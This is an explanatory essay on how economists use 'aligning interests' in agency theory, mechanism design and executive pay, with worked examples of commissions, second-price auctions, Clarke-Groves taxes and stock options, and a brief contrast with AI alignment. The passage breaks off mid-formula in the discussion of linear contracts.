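# Aligning interests: the phrase in mechanism design, executive pay and AI

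## What do economists mean by aligning interests?

In economics, aligning interests means arranging rules or payments so that people acting in their own interest end up doing what someone else wants. Two fields use this idea. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those for an auction or a vote, so that self-interested participants bring about a good result. Agency theory is the study of how one person should pay another to act on their behalf, and its best-known application is executive pay. AI researchers now also speak of aligned and misaligned systems.

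A furniture shop is a simple example of the problem. The owner hires a salesperson and goes off to run the rest of the business. She sells 10 sofas in a good week and 4 in a bad one, and the owner makes $200 on each sofa before paying her. Three weeks in four are good if she works hard, but only one in four if she coasts. Working hard is tiring, and she would want $100 a week to make up for it.

On a flat wage of $600 a week, she earns the same whether or not she works hard, so she coasts. She sells 5.5 sofas a week on average, which leaves the owner with $500 after her wage. Suppose the owner instead offers $400 a week plus $40 a sofa. Hard work sells three more sofas in an average week, which brings her $120 in commission against $100 worth of trouble, so she works hard. Her pay averages $740, or $640 after allowing for the trouble, and the owner's average take rises to $960, so both are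 better off.

Economists call the owner the principal and the salesperson the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. Other economists use the terms well beyond employment. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, applies them to patients and physicians, landlords and sharecroppers, and car crashes. In a crash, the careless driver counts as the agent of the person whose car he hits, which Arrow admits is odd.

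The owner can't pay for hard work directly because he can't see it. Nor can he reliably infer it from the sales book, because even a hard worker has a bad week one time in four. This is moral hazard, in which the principal cannot observe the agent's actions, so pay must depend on results. The name comes from fire insurance, which makes a policyholder less careful and can even give him a reason to burn down the insured building. In *Popular information*, a lay account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) attribute the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect observation. Both are necessary, because the owner would not need to pay commission to a salesperson who cared about the shop as he does, or to one whose every move he could watch.

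The salesperson may also know things that the owner doesn't, such as that a hotel down the road is about to refurnish, which will make next month's sales easy. Economists call such knowledge private information. If the owner asks her to name her own sales target, she has a reason to name a low one. Arrow describes the same difficulty in a socialist economy with many separate producers, where each knows what it could make and may hide it so that the planners will ask for less. The principal needs to get at the truth. Economists call a set of rules incentive compatible when following them, usually by reporting truthfully, is in each participant's own interest.

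Commission also makes the salesperson's pay riskier. It now varies between $560 and $800 a week, and much of the variation is luck. If agents didn't mind risk, the solution would be easy. Arrow gives the example of a farm tenant who pays the landlord a fixed rent and keeps everything else, and so has full reason to work. But most people do mind large risks, and no company president could personally absorb the ups and downs of the company's income, so the contract has to trade off incentives against insurance.

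Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can observe effort, the best contract is a flat payment for the right amount of it, and the machine runs for 1 unit of time on average. If he can observe only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays more the longer it lasts, and the average drops to half a unit. Their combined welfare, on Holmstrom's measure, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. In this model, even the best contract based on running time alone brings their interests closer without fully aligning them.

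### Who controls a large company

A shopkeeper can drop in to check on the staff, but a large company may have many thousands of owners and is run by hired managers. Each owner holds shares, which are small portions of ownership that carry a claim on the profits and usually a vote for the directors. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith wrote that company directors are "managers rather of other people's money than of their own". He predicted negligence and waste because directors could not be expected to watch over that money as partners watch over theirs.

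This remark comes from the section on trading companies, which Edwin Cannan found was entirely new in the third edition, at the end of 1784. His comparison of the early editions appears as Standard Ebooks' *Editor’s Introduction*. Economists usually date the remark to 1776 instead, when the book first came out. The section also hints at a remedy. Smith observed that directors who do not trade privately have a private interest connected with the prosperity of the company's trade, and are therefore more likely to keep up the forts and garrisons that defend it.

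Smith did not count how many companies fitted his argument. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, did so for the United States. Means examined who had the power in practice to choose the board of directors at the 200 largest railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Managers had that power in 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth. In most of the rest, control lay with a large minority shareholder or with someone using a legal device such as a pyramid, in which one company owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third, and so on. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railroads, with assets of more than two billion dollars, on an investment of under twenty million.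 The figures are rough, since Means had reasonably definite information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and describes many of the classifications as careful guesses.

Managers who own almost no stock keep control through shareholder elections. A small shareholder's vote has almost no effect at the annual meeting, so in practice he either doesn't vote or signs a proxy, a form that transfers his vote to a committee. The existing managers appoint the committee, and the committee elects the directors. The managers can therefore virtually choose their own successors unless the shareholders revolt, and Means records a few such revolts.

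In 1932 Means and the law professor Adolf Berle published the findings in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The book was also about the power of large corporations, but Tsuk (2005) notes that corporate lawyers remember it for the separation of ownership and control, in which one group of people has the money at stake and another makes the decisions.

*The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) sorts earlier writers' worries about managers into four: they may slack, spend company money on their own comforts, expand the company to run something bigger, or take its wealth outright. Smith worried about slacking, while Berle and Means worried that managers would take the company's wealth, and thought the interests of those in control were "often radically opposed to those of ownership".

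Pay works well against some of these problems and poorly against others. If a manager who owns 5% of the company spends a dollar on a needless corporate jet, the waste costs her 5 cents as a shareholder. Ma and Shleifer put her private pleasure from that dollar at only a few cents, so even a modest stake can be enough to stop her. If she pockets the dollar instead, she gains all of it and still loses only 5 cents. The same stake does almost nothing to deter theft, which is why Berle and Means put their hopes in the law.

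### How shares and options pay

Pay that depends on the share price is an executive's closest equivalent to a sales commission. The simple way to provide it is to give her shares. The other common way is to give her stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, the exercise price. An option is "at the money" if its exercise price equals the share price on the day the company grants it.

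Suppose the share price is $50 on that day, and the company grants an executive one share and one option at the money. If the price later rises to $70, she can use the option to buy a share for $50 and gain $20. If it falls to $30, she can leave the option unused. The option's payoff is therefore the later share price minus $50, or zero if that would be negative.

| Later share price | Change in the value of a share | Payoff from the option |
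|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$20 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | $0 |
| $70 | +$20 | $20 |
| $90 | +$40 | $40 |

Above $50, the option gains dollar for dollar with the share, so the executive and the shareholders both want the price to go up. Below $50, shareholders lose with every further fall, but the executive doesn't, because the option is already at zero. Suppose the executive can choose between a safe plan that takes the price to $55 and a gamble that takes it to $80 or $20 with equal chances. The shareholders do better with the safe plan, since the price under the gamble averages $50, but the executive's option pays an average of $15 under the gamble and only $5 under the safe plan.

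Shares and options also reward executives for good luck and penalize them for bad, because share prices move with the whole economy. Ellingsen and colleagues give the standard advice from contract theory, which is to judge the company's share price against those of similar firms.

### Three things one can align

Moving a salesperson from a flat wage to commission changes what her hard work earns her, but she likes money and dislikes effort exactly as much as before. This is easy to miss because "aligning interests" can refer to at least three different tasks, only one of which involves changing what anyone wants.

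One job is to align outcomes with a social goal by choosing rules. Take a government selling the right to drill for oil. Each bidder may have made its own geological studies, and the government hasn't seen them. It might want the drilling rights to go to whichever firm can make the most of them, and it looks for auction rules under which self-interested bids produce that result. The bidders need not care about the goal, or even know what it is. (The goal may also be narrower than the public good. Arrow remarks that much of the work on auctions aims at the most revenue for the seller.)

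Another is to set a person's pay so that their payoff aligns with someone else's. Commission and executive stock are examples. Jensen and Meckling describe the general problem as getting an agent to "behave as if he were maximizing the 'principal's' welfare", and the words "as if" are accurate because the agent is still maximizing his own welfare.

The mathematics makes the same assumption. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross gave the agent a utility function *G* and the principal a utility function *U*, each a fixed description of how much that person values money and minds risk. The agent's action, together with luck, produces a payoff *w*, out of which the agent receives a fee *f*(*w*). The agent picks the action that maximizes the expected value of *G*(*f*(*w*)). The principal, anticipating this, controls only the fee schedule *f* and picks the one that maximizes the expected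 value of *U*(*w* − *f*(*w*)), subject to the agent getting enough to take the job.

Ross also considered the case in which some schedule makes *U*(*w* − *f*(*w*)) equal to a positive constant times *G*(*f*(*w*)), plus another constant. The two people then rank all risky prospects identically, and the agent always chooses the action that the principal most desires. The schedule fully aligns their interests without changing *G*. Holmstrom adds a dislike of work itself, which Ross's agent lacks. This creates what Holmstrom calls an inherent difference in objectives, and he too treats it as a fact about the agent that the contract must work around.

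The remaining job is to align a person's or a machine's own goals by changing what they want. Parents and professional schools attempt this, but economists, though aware of it, have mostly left it to others. Arrow points out that physicians fit the definition of an agent almost perfectly, since patients can't check how diligent they are. Agency theory would therefore imply tying the fee to the patient's recovery, but in practice nobody does. Arrow attributes much of physicians' diligence to systems of ethics they absorb during their education, and some to formal punishment and reputation. He places such influences beyond the usual boundaries of economic analysis.

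Mechanism design and the theory of pay take the agent's wants as given. AI developers, by contrast, shape what a system pursues by training it, and when they ask whether it is aligned, they are usually asking about the goals it has ended up with. Explaining how a phrase about choosing rules and pay came to be applied to AI requires two histories, one of the words and one of the ideas, because AI researchers could have picked up either without the other.

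## What makes a set of rules incentive compatible?

Mechanism design grew out of an argument about socialism. In the 1930s and 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner maintained that central planners could in principle copy a free market and even improve on it by correcting its failures. Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises thought this was impossible. Economists at the time couldn't settle the matter, as Myerson explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). They could show that free markets use resources efficiently under some conditions, but this didn't prove that planners would do any worse.

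In 1945 Hayek argued that planners lack the knowledge they need. To decide how much timber to send to each town, a planner would have to know what every builder could do with it and how much every family wanted a house. Nobody knows all of that, but in a market nobody has to, because each builder can decide how much timber to buy by looking at its price. Later economists made this precise, as Maskin recounts in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (2015). In a market with *r* goods, each consumer needs to know only *r* prices and report only *r* quantities. If one person's consumption doesn't directly affect anyone else, no other way of reaching an efficient result requires people to know and report less.

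Hayek's argument suggested comparing markets and planning bureaus as systems of communication. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota, expressed this idea mathematically in 1960. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, turns each combination of messages into an outcome. Markets, central plans, auctions and elections all fit this definition. Hurwicz and others at first mainly studied how much communication and calculation each mechanism needed.

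In 1972 Hurwicz asked whether participants would report truthfully, since a builder might ask the planner for more timber than he needs. Myerson regards this question as the field's turning point.

Hurwicz also introduced the term "incentive compatible", but accounts differ on when. Neeman, in the encyclopedia entry *Mechanism Design*, gives 1959. Ledyard (1989), in *Incentive Compatibility*, cites page 320 of a chapter Hurwicz published in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for the Nobel prize Hurwicz shared with Myerson and Maskin, also credits the 1972 chapter.

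The earlier date probably comes from the paper that most economists cite as Hurwicz (1960), which Neeman lists under 1959, at pages 27 to 46 of a collection. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, call incentive compatibility "a term due to Hurwicz (1972)" and add that he had hinted at it on page 28 of the 1960 paper. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, instead trace the formal definition to a paper they date to 1962, but they give no page. The best date for the term is 1972, because Dasgupta and colleagues wrote only seven years after the 1972 chapter and distinguished the term from the earlier hint. Part of the idea was already present in 1960.

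### A definition and an auction

The simplest mechanisms to study ask people directly for their private information. Economists call these direct mechanisms and call a participant's private information her type. In an auction, her type is what the object is worth to her, and she can lie about it.

Write *t* for her true type, *r* for any type she might report, and *s* for the reports of everyone else. The mechanism produces an outcome *h*(*r*, *s*), and her payoff from that outcome is *u*(*h*(*r*, *s*), *t*). The mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if, for every participant and for every *t*, *r* and *s*,

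*u*(*h*(*t*, *s*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*h*(*r*, *s*), *t*).

In words, telling the truth is at least as good for her as any lie, whatever the others report. This is the sense in which the Academy presents Hurwicz's 1972 notion. Economists later added a weaker version, called Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires only that, for every *t* and *r*,

E[*u*(*h*(*t*, *s*), *t*)] ≥ E[*u*(*h*(*r*, *s*), *t*)],

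where E is the average over the types that the others might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and where the others report truthfully. Under the weaker version, a participant may regret her honesty once she learns what the others said, as long as honesty was the best choice on average. She also has to form a view of the other participants, which she can skip when truth is a dominant strategy.

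Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla submit sealed bids for a painting that is worth $100 to Ann, $80 to Ben and $60 to Carla. If the winner pays her own bid, Ann gains nothing by bidding $100. She should bid less, by an amount that depends on what she expects Ben and Carla to bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid truthfully, Ann gets the painting for $80 and gains $20.

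Ann might try bidding $70 in the hope of a bargain. Ben would then win with his bid of $80, and she would lose her $20 gain. Ben, who gets nothing when everyone is honest, might try bidding $110. He would win but pay Ann's bid of $100 for a painting worth $80 to him, leaving him $20 worse off.

The same reasoning covers every possible bid. Let *p* be the highest bid that anyone else makes. Ann pays *p* if she wins, so her bid affects whether she wins but not the price. She wants to win if *p* is below $100 and lose if it is above, and bidding exactly $100 achieves both. Bidding truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy, and the painting goes to the person who values it most, even though the auctioneer didn't know anyone's value beforehand.

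### Sharing the cost of a bridge

Public goods, such as clean air or a drainage system, looked like a harder case because everyone benefits once they exist, whoever paid. In 1954 Paul Samuelson argued that no mechanism would get people to pay for the right amount of them, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Economists generally agreed until Edward Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973, in *Incentives in Teams*, found rules that gave people no reason to give false signals.

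Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are also neighbours considering a footbridge over a stream. It would cost $90, split equally, and is worth $50 to Ann, $30 to Ben and $20 to Carla. They should build it, since it is worth $100 in all. But suppose they ask each other what it is worth and build it if the total exceeds $90. Each would pay $30 whatever they said, so Ann has a reason to say that the bridge is worth $500 to her, and Carla has a reason to say that it is worth nothing.

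The Clarke-Groves rule taxes anyone whose report changes the decision. The tax equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else, calculated from their own reports.

| | Value of bridge | Share of cost | Gain before tax | Combined gain of the other two | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $50 | $30 | $20 | −$10 | $10 |
| Ben | $30 | $30 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Carla | $20 | $30 | −$10 | $20 | $0 |

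Ben and Carla would together pay $60 for a bridge worth $50 to them, so without Ann's report the bridge would not be built. Her report changes that decision and leaves them $10 worse off, so she pays a $10 tax. Neither Ben's report nor Carla's changes the decision, so they pay no tax.

Ann still comes out $10 ahead. Exaggerating would not lower her tax, which depends only on what Ben and Carla report. She could avoid it by reporting less than $40, but then there would be no bridge. Carla could stop the bridge by reporting less than $10. That would save her $10, but she would owe $20 in tax, which is the combined gain Ann and Ben would lose.

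The second-price auction works on the same principle. Ann's win keeps the painting from Ben, who values it at $80, so she pays $80. Economists call these rules Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, named partly after William Vickrey, who had the basic idea in a 1961 paper on auctions.

The neighbours have now paid $100 for a $90 bridge, and they can't hand back the extra $10 without giving someone a reason to lie. Suppose they split it equally, so that each gets $3.33. Ben could then do better by reporting $25 instead of $30. The reports would add up to $95, so the bridge would still go ahead, but Ann's tax would rise to $15 and Ben's share of it to $5. Carla has a similar reason to lie. The neighbours could keep everyone honest by throwing the money away, but only by wasting the $10.

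Other versions of the rule raise too little money. The version the Academy describes has no equal shares. Each person pays the cost of the bridge minus the total that the others report. Ann would pay $40, Ben $20 and Carla $10, which leaves the neighbours $20 short. Each would gain $10, the bridge's whole net benefit, so nobody would want to lie.

Groves modeled a conglomerate whose head coordinates its divisions using what their managers report. A manager may get more for his own division by sending false information. Groves considered two familiar ways of paying managers. The head could pay a wage only to those who make the right decision, but he would already have to know what that decision was. He could instead give every manager a share of total profit, which takes much less knowledge, but then one manager's mistake lowers everyone's pay. Groves proved that other pay rules would get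 the managers to report accurately and decide well, with the head needing only the information they give him.

### Why economists can look only at truthful mechanisms

A designer does not have to ask participants for the truth. In many auctions, winners pay their own bids, and bidders routinely bid less than the object is worth to them. A designer could also invent any number of stranger rules, with several rounds or with messages that have no obvious meaning. With so many possible rules, it is hard to see how anyone could identify the best mechanism, or prove that no mechanism can achieve a given goal.

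Myerson's lecture gives the example of a seller whose object is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer. All four values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two.

If the object is worth nothing to the seller, and he and the buyer are both honest, he sells for $10 half the time and for $50 the other half, an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80, he sells only half the time, to a buyer who values it at $100, but he gets $90. That averages $45, so he lies, and the mediator's plan is not incentive compatible.

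An equilibrium is a situation in which neither person can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of this plan, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer tells the truth, so the object sells for $90 whenever it is worth $100 to the buyer. The mediator could get the same result with a different plan, in which she ignores the seller's report and recommends a sale at $90 whenever the buyer reports $100. The seller then has no reason to lie.

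According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes and in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

The proof is short. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, and suppose that a participant of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). Now build a direct mechanism that asks for her type and sends the corresponding message for her. If she reports *r*, it sends *m*(*r*) and carries out whatever the original rules prescribe. Suppose she could gain by reporting *r* when her type is really *t*. Then she could have gained in the original mechanism by sending *m*(*r*) instead of *m*(*t*). But *m*(*t*) was already her best message, or she would not have been in equilibrium. So she can't gain by lying. (Myerson's version is that "nobody can gain by lying to himself".)

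Economists can therefore search for the best mechanism among only the truthful direct ones, writing the honesty requirement as a set of inequalities that the mechanism must satisfy. They can also prove that no mechanism will achieve a given goal by showing that no truthful direct one will. Allan Gibbard published the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the next few years. Myerson later widened it to cover hidden actions as well as hidden information, so the same mathematics applies to the pay contracts of agency theory.

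Dasgupta and colleagues note that this result doesn't guarantee a mechanism that works in practice. The direct mechanism may have equilibria besides the truthful one, with worse outcomes, and economists have commonly assumed that people will tell the truth when doing so is an equilibrium. Real bidders sometimes find another equilibrium. The Academy describes auctions in which bidders tacitly divide the goods at a very low price, each bidding aggressively for his expected share so that nobody else tries to take it. It cites an account of such implicit collusion in the British electricity market.

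### What no mechanism can do

Hurwicz's 1972 chapter also contained the field's first important negative result. It concerns an ordinary economy in which a limited number of people trade goods with one another. He showed that no mechanism for such an economy can have all of these properties:

- Telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone.
- Nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed out.
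- The outcome is always Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off.

Even a market is not incentive compatible when it has few traders. A large buyer can hold the price down by acting as if she wanted less than she does, and too little is traded as a result. Nobody can catch her, because nobody else knows how much she wants.

The problem becomes smaller as the number of traders grows and each one has less influence on prices. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that in economies so large that no consumer can affect prices, any mechanism that is both incentive compatible and Pareto optimal must lead to the same trades as a market. Maskin takes this as support for Hayek's view that the market has no rival in this respect. But the argument doesn't extend to public goods, and Maskin finds no sign that Hayek foresaw the Clarke-Groves solution.

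Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a broader result about voting. Suppose nine people choose among candidates A, B and C, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Four people like A best, three like B best, and two like C best and A least. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. But if the two who like C best vote for B instead, B wins with five, which they prefer to A winning.

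The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorship is the only voting rule that always makes honesty a dominant strategy when at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under dictatorship, one voter chosen beforehand always gets their favourite.

This theorem doesn't apply to Ann and her neighbours because their preferences take a special form. Money can compensate them for any outcome, and the Clarke-Groves rule assumes that what the bridge is worth to each of them doesn't depend on how rich they are. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that economists had found mechanisms that make telling the truth a dominant strategy only in rather special settings, such as this one, or in economies too large for one person's lie to matter.

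Many economists therefore turned to the Bayesian version. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet used it to fix the budget problem, with a mechanism for public goods that leads to an efficient decision and collects exactly the right amount of money. But some people would rather not take part once they know their own type. Carla would rather not take part under the Clarke-Groves rule either, since the bridge leaves her $10 worse off. In 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if a project needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their open fields much earlier than French ones, where such decisions had to be unanimous.

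Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private trades run into the same conflict. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer who each know only their own value for the object, are free to refuse to trade, and get no money from outside. If it is uncertain which of them values the object more, no mechanism can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more, even if the mechanism only has to meet the weaker, Bayesian kind of incentive compatibility.

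Myerson's mediator wants a seller who values the object at $0 to admit it, so she has to make lying less profitable, which she can do only by calling off some worthwhile trades. Under the plan that loses the fewest, a seller who reports $80 and a buyer who reports $100 trade at $80, but only five times in six. A seller who values the object at $0 then makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or not, so he gains nothing by lying. The mediator treats a buyer who reports $20 in the same way. Overall, she loses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve, and by the revelation principle no other mechanism could do better.

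The loss can be larger when values vary more finely. Suppose the seller's and the buyer's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. They could use a double auction, in which both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In its best equilibrium, they trade only when the object is worth at least $25 more to the buyer, so about 44% of worthwhile trades fail. The failed trades are those with the least to gain, so the pair still get 84% of the total gain possible if each knew the other's value. The theorem implies that this is the most any mechanism can achieve.

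This matters for a government that sells drilling rights or radio frequencies. If it sells them to the wrong firm, a later sale to a firm that could make better use of them may never happen, because both firms would have private information. The Academy concludes that getting the first allocation right can be of the utmost importance.

### The word "align"

By the early 1980s, economists had developed the idea of fitting rules to people's self-interest well, but they described it in other terms. Groves describes an organization whose objective "may not be coincident with the members' individual objectives", and looks for ways to get employees to make decisions "conforming to the organizational interest". Dasgupta and colleagues write of "implementing" a social choice rule when people have "an incentive to misrepresent". Either paper could easily have introduced its subject as aligning interests.

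Even much later, writers on mechanism design did not need the word "alignment". Maskin uses it only once in his 2015 article on Hayek, to describe prices that bring supply and demand into line. Neeman writes of getting people to act "in accordance with" the designer's objectives.

The word "align" appears in descriptions of the field from around the time of the 2007 prize or later. The University of Minnesota's *Leo Hurwicz*, an undated page about the prize, quotes an unattributed description of mechanism design as the art of producing institutions that "align individual incentives with overall social goals". In the foreword to Trockel's *Social Design* (2019), a memorial volume for Hurwicz, the economist Hervé Moulin mentions a chapter on why Bayesian mechanisms "may or may not align incentives and full efficiency".

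These few texts suggest that "align" was not a technical term in mechanism design in the 1970s, unlike "incentive compatible", and that later writers used it to explain the idea to others. If so, the field's founding papers are an unlikely source for the phrase, even if AI researchers owe a lot to the ideas in them. The sample is too small to rule out that someone in the field wrote "align" in the 1970s.

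## How did agency theory become an argument for paying executives in stock?

Agency theory is a more likely source for the phrase than mechanism design, but it didn't start with executive pay. Ross introduced the theory in 1973 with general examples, such as an employer and an employee, or the state and the governed. He mentioned companies only near the end, where he called the manager of a firm "essentially an agent of the shareholders". He expected the theory to help explain how such managers behave, but didn't pursue the question.

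Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science at the same university, was also working on a theory of agency at the time. He writes in *Origin of the Theory of Agency* that he developed it in the autumn of 1972 out of an interest in bureaucracy and public choice.

Ross's main result was that, for a broad class of tasks, the need to motivate the agent causes no loss of efficiency. These include estimation problems, in which the agent has to guess an unknown quantity as closely as possible. But Ross's agent, unlike most managers, does not dislike work.

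Jensen and Meckling came to agency theory through teaching executives at the University of Rochester who doubted that economic theory was any use in running a business. According to Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling’s definition*, their colleague Karl Brunner then asked them for a controversial lecture in the spirit of Milton Friedman, who had portrayed executives as agents of the stockholders. Jensen and Meckling agreed with this portrayal but decided they couldn't claim that companies actually maximize profits, because only individuals act, and each has their own aims.

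Referees for the *Bell Journal of Economics* rejected the paper outright in 1975. Eugene Fama then accepted it, unsolicited, for the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Jensen had founded and was editing. Jensen made the paper the lead article.

### An owner who sells part of her company

Suppose Dana owns and runs a company worth $2 million. She would like a grander office, which is worth $70,000 to her but would cost the company $100,000 and bring in no extra business. As the sole owner she would bear the whole cost, so she doesn't buy it.

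Now suppose she sells 40% of the shares and stays on as manager. The office would still lower the company's value by $100,000, but her 60% stake would lose only $60,000. She orders the office, and the company's value falls to $1.9 million.

Buyers who didn't expect this would pay $800,000 for their 40% and lose $40,000. Buyers who did expect it would pay 40% of $1.9 million, which is $760,000.

| | Dana keeps all the shares | Buyers don't foresee the office | Buyers foresee the office | Buyers foresee it, and an auditor rules it out for $10,000 |
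|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the sale | $0 | $800,000 | $760,000 | $796,000 |
| Value of the shares she keeps | $2,000,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,194,000 |
| Worth of the office to her | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,010,000 | $1,970,000 | $1,990,000 |

If the buyers foresee the office, Dana ends up $30,000 worse off than if she had kept all the shares. Jensen and Meckling proved that, in general, when buyers judge correctly on average how a manager will behave, the seller bears the entire fall in the company's value.

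She therefore has a reason to prevent herself from ordering the office. If an auditor can guarantee for $10,000 that she won't order it, she gains $20,000 by having the company hire him. She gains the same amount if the buyers pay his fee, because they would take it off the price they offer for her shares. But if he charged $40,000, she would do better to order the office and accept less for her shares.

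Jensen and Meckling call such spending monitoring when the principal does it and bonding when the agent does. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending, and the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones best for the principal. Without the auditor, the agency cost of Dana's sale is the $100,000 fall in the company's value, although she gets $70,000 of enjoyment in return. Hiring him reduces the cost to his $10,000 fee.

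She may well sell despite these costs. The cash could pay for a profitable project that she can't afford alone, or let her spread her savings instead of keeping everything in one company.

Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably about effort rather than perks. A manager with a smaller stake has less reason to search out new ventures, which take work and cause anxiety. By the same arithmetic, Dana would pass up a project that adds $100,000 to the company's value if she held 60% of the shares and avoiding the trouble were worth more than $60,000 to her.

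Most earlier work on agency was normative, asking how people should write contracts. Jensen and Meckling describe their focus as "almost entirely on the positive aspects", meaning that they wanted to explain the contracts people actually sign rather than recommend better ones. They assume that owners and managers have already found the best arrangement open to them, and ask what it will look like. Agency costs therefore don't show that anyone has made a mistake. Jensen and Meckling compare calling these costs wasteful to complaining that iron ore isn't free.

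Incentive pay is a small part of the paper, listed with audits and budget restrictions as a way to control a manager. Stock options come up near the end, as a way to make managers less cautious. A manager's salary is rather like a loan to the company, since he gets a fixed amount if it survives and nothing extra if it thrives. He may therefore avoid risks that the shareholders would like him to take, and options encourage him to take them.

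In the paper, borrowing is another way to give a manager a larger stake. Suppose a company needs $10 million and its manager has $2 million. If she raises the other $8 million by selling shares, she owns 20% of the company's stock. If she borrows $6 million and sells only $2 million of shares, she owns half. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, treats debt and managers' incentives as the paper's two remedies for agency costs.

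Borrowing has its own agency costs, because a manager with little of her own money at stake can gamble with the lenders' money, keeping most of the gains and leaving them most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000.

Two gaps in the model matter for what came later. Outside shareholders have no votes, so nobody can dismiss the manager. The model also starts with a sole owner who then sells part of the company. Jensen and Meckling had not applied their analysis to very large corporations whose managers own little or no stock. They call this one of its most serious limitations and leave that work to a future paper. Berle and Means had worried about those companies, which later became the main targets of the argument for stock pay.

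### Choosing what to pay for

A board that wants to reward results has to choose a performance measure, an observable number that pay depends on, such as the share price or reported profit. In 1979, Holmstrom worked out when a contract that already uses one measure benefits from a second.

When the principal already observes a result, also basing the agent's pay on an extra measure can make both people better off if, and only if, the measure provides information about the agent's action that the result does not. Using a measure without such information would only make part of the agent's pay random. But any informative measure has some value, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

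Holmstrom extended the example of the repairman, whose effort affects how long a machine runs. Suppose the machine can also stop because a part outside the repairman's control fails. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was that one, even if the machine ran for the same length of time.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom compares the best contract to the work of a statistician. In the furniture shop, a good week is three times as likely if the salesperson works hard, and a bad week is three times as likely if she coasts. The contract rewards her for a good week and penalizes her for a bad one, as if the owner were trying to infer whether she had worked hard. Holmstrom finds this surprising because the owner in the model knows the contract and her preferences, so he already knows that she will work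 hard.

The 1979 proof relies on a shortcut called the first-order approach, which checks only that no small change in effort would benefit the agent, rather than comparing his effort with every alternative. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau and Gottlieb, 2018) extends the analysis to cases where the shortcut is invalid.

Holmstrom's result implies that a good contract would use any number that helps separate an executive's work from luck, not just the share price. This is the reasoning behind the standard advice to compare a company's shares with those of similar firms.

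The advice has exceptions. Holmstrom warns in the lecture against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because doing so would distort their investment decisions. An executive whose pay didn't depend on the oil price would have less reason to drill more when the price is high.

### How large a share?

The theory also specifies how strongly pay should depend on results. Its simplest version uses a linear contract, which pays a fixed wage plus a constant share of the result, like the salesperson's commission.

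Economists needed a reason to study such simple contracts, because James Mirrlees had found an example in which a much stranger contract does better. If luck follows a bell curve, the principal can pay a flat wage and threaten a severe punishment for an extremely bad result. Such a result is overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked, and it almost never happens to an agent who works hard. The principal can get as close as he likes to the outcome he would achieve by watching the agent directly if he makes the punishment harsh and rare enough.

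Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 why pay that rises at a constant rate with results can be better than pay tied to a target. In practice, agents can see how they are doing and adjust their effort. A salesperson with a monthly target may stop trying once she has met it, or once she has no hope of meeting it. With a constant commission, she earns the same from the next sale however many she has already made.

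Suppose an executive's effort *e* adds *e* to the company's value, on average, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount with variance σ². She receives a fixed wage *a* and a share *b* of the result. Her effort costs her ½*ce*², so each extra bit of work is more tiresome than the last, and *c* measures how quickly it becomes so. She also dislikes risk. Under the model's assumptions, the risk in her pay bothers her as much as losing ½*rb*²σ² for certain, where *r* measures how much she minds it. Her pay is therefore worth

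*a* + *be* − ½*ce*² − ½*rb*²σ².

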